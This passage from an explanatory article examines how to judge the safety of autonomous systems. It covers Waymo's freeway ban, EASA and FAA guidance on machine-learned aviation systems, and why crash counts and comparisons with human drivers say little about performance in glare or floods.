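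The problem continued after the recall. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another incident involved police vehicles on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site, and it restricted its freeway service elsewhere while it reviewed its performance. The ban was unrelated to the flooding a week later.

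### What aviation regulators ask for

The taxiing networks that researchers tested in X-Plane are experimental and have no service record. Airliners that land automatically have long followed radio signals rather than camera images processed by a neural network. This was still true in 2024, when the European regulator, EASA, issued detailed guidance on machine learning and its US counterpart, the FAA, published a roadmap.

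Under EASA's guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a learned system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check how the trained network behaves in adverse ones. The FAA's roadmap is more general and favours gaining experience first with uses where a failure would do little harm.

Neither document sets a pass mark for wet or rubber-covered runways. A developer would have to decide whether the system's approved conditions include such surfaces. If they do, the developer needs images of many different wet and rubber-stained runways with known aircraft positions, and the public datasets contain few of these. If the surfaces are excluded, the aircraft or its crew needs a reliable way to recognise them and switch to another means of guidance. Recognising poor visibility is itself hard, as the Tesla investigation shows.

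### Rates and the comparison with human drivers

A single well-documented accident proves that a failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, we also need to know how many times cars drove through the same condition without failing. For example, nine crashes in 10 million miles of glare, fog and dust would be about one per 1.1 million miles, while nine in a billion such miles would be about one per 111 million.

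NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage for each month since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model. Even a complete answer would not give the rate, because the agency did not ask for mileage by visibility. A car that fails to recognise glare can't reliably log its exposure to glare, so someone would have to estimate it from the sun's position, the weather and the direction of the road.

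The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it. This sensibly covers cases where the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, but it also includes some crashes that the driver caused after taking over.

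Waymo answers its critics by saying that its cars crash far less often than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This may be true, but it is almost no evidence of how safely the cars drive on flooded roads. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles in all conditions, while a robotaxi has 0.2 on ordinary roads and ten on flooded ones, which make up a thousandth of its mileage. The robotaxi's overall rate is then 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21, which is 79% lower than the human rate even though it crashes ten times as often as humans in floods.

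Pauses in service further complicate the comparison. When Waymo takes its cars off the road before a storm, its record excludes some of the most dangerous miles, while many human drivers keep driving and have those miles included in theirs. The pauses benefit passengers who would otherwise have been on the road, but they aren't evidence that the cars handle water better. Crash counts also leave out delays, such as when a car stops in a passable lane and holds up hundreds of people.

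Human drivers do not always handle floods well. On the same morning that the Waymo stopped on Oak Street, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars in floodwater elsewhere in San Francisco. A fair comparison would count how many Waymos and how many human drivers drove into deep water, and how many of each blocked a road that was still passable, on the same flooded streets at the same hour. Waymo could get its counts from its own logs, but someone would have to count the human drivers using traffic cameras.
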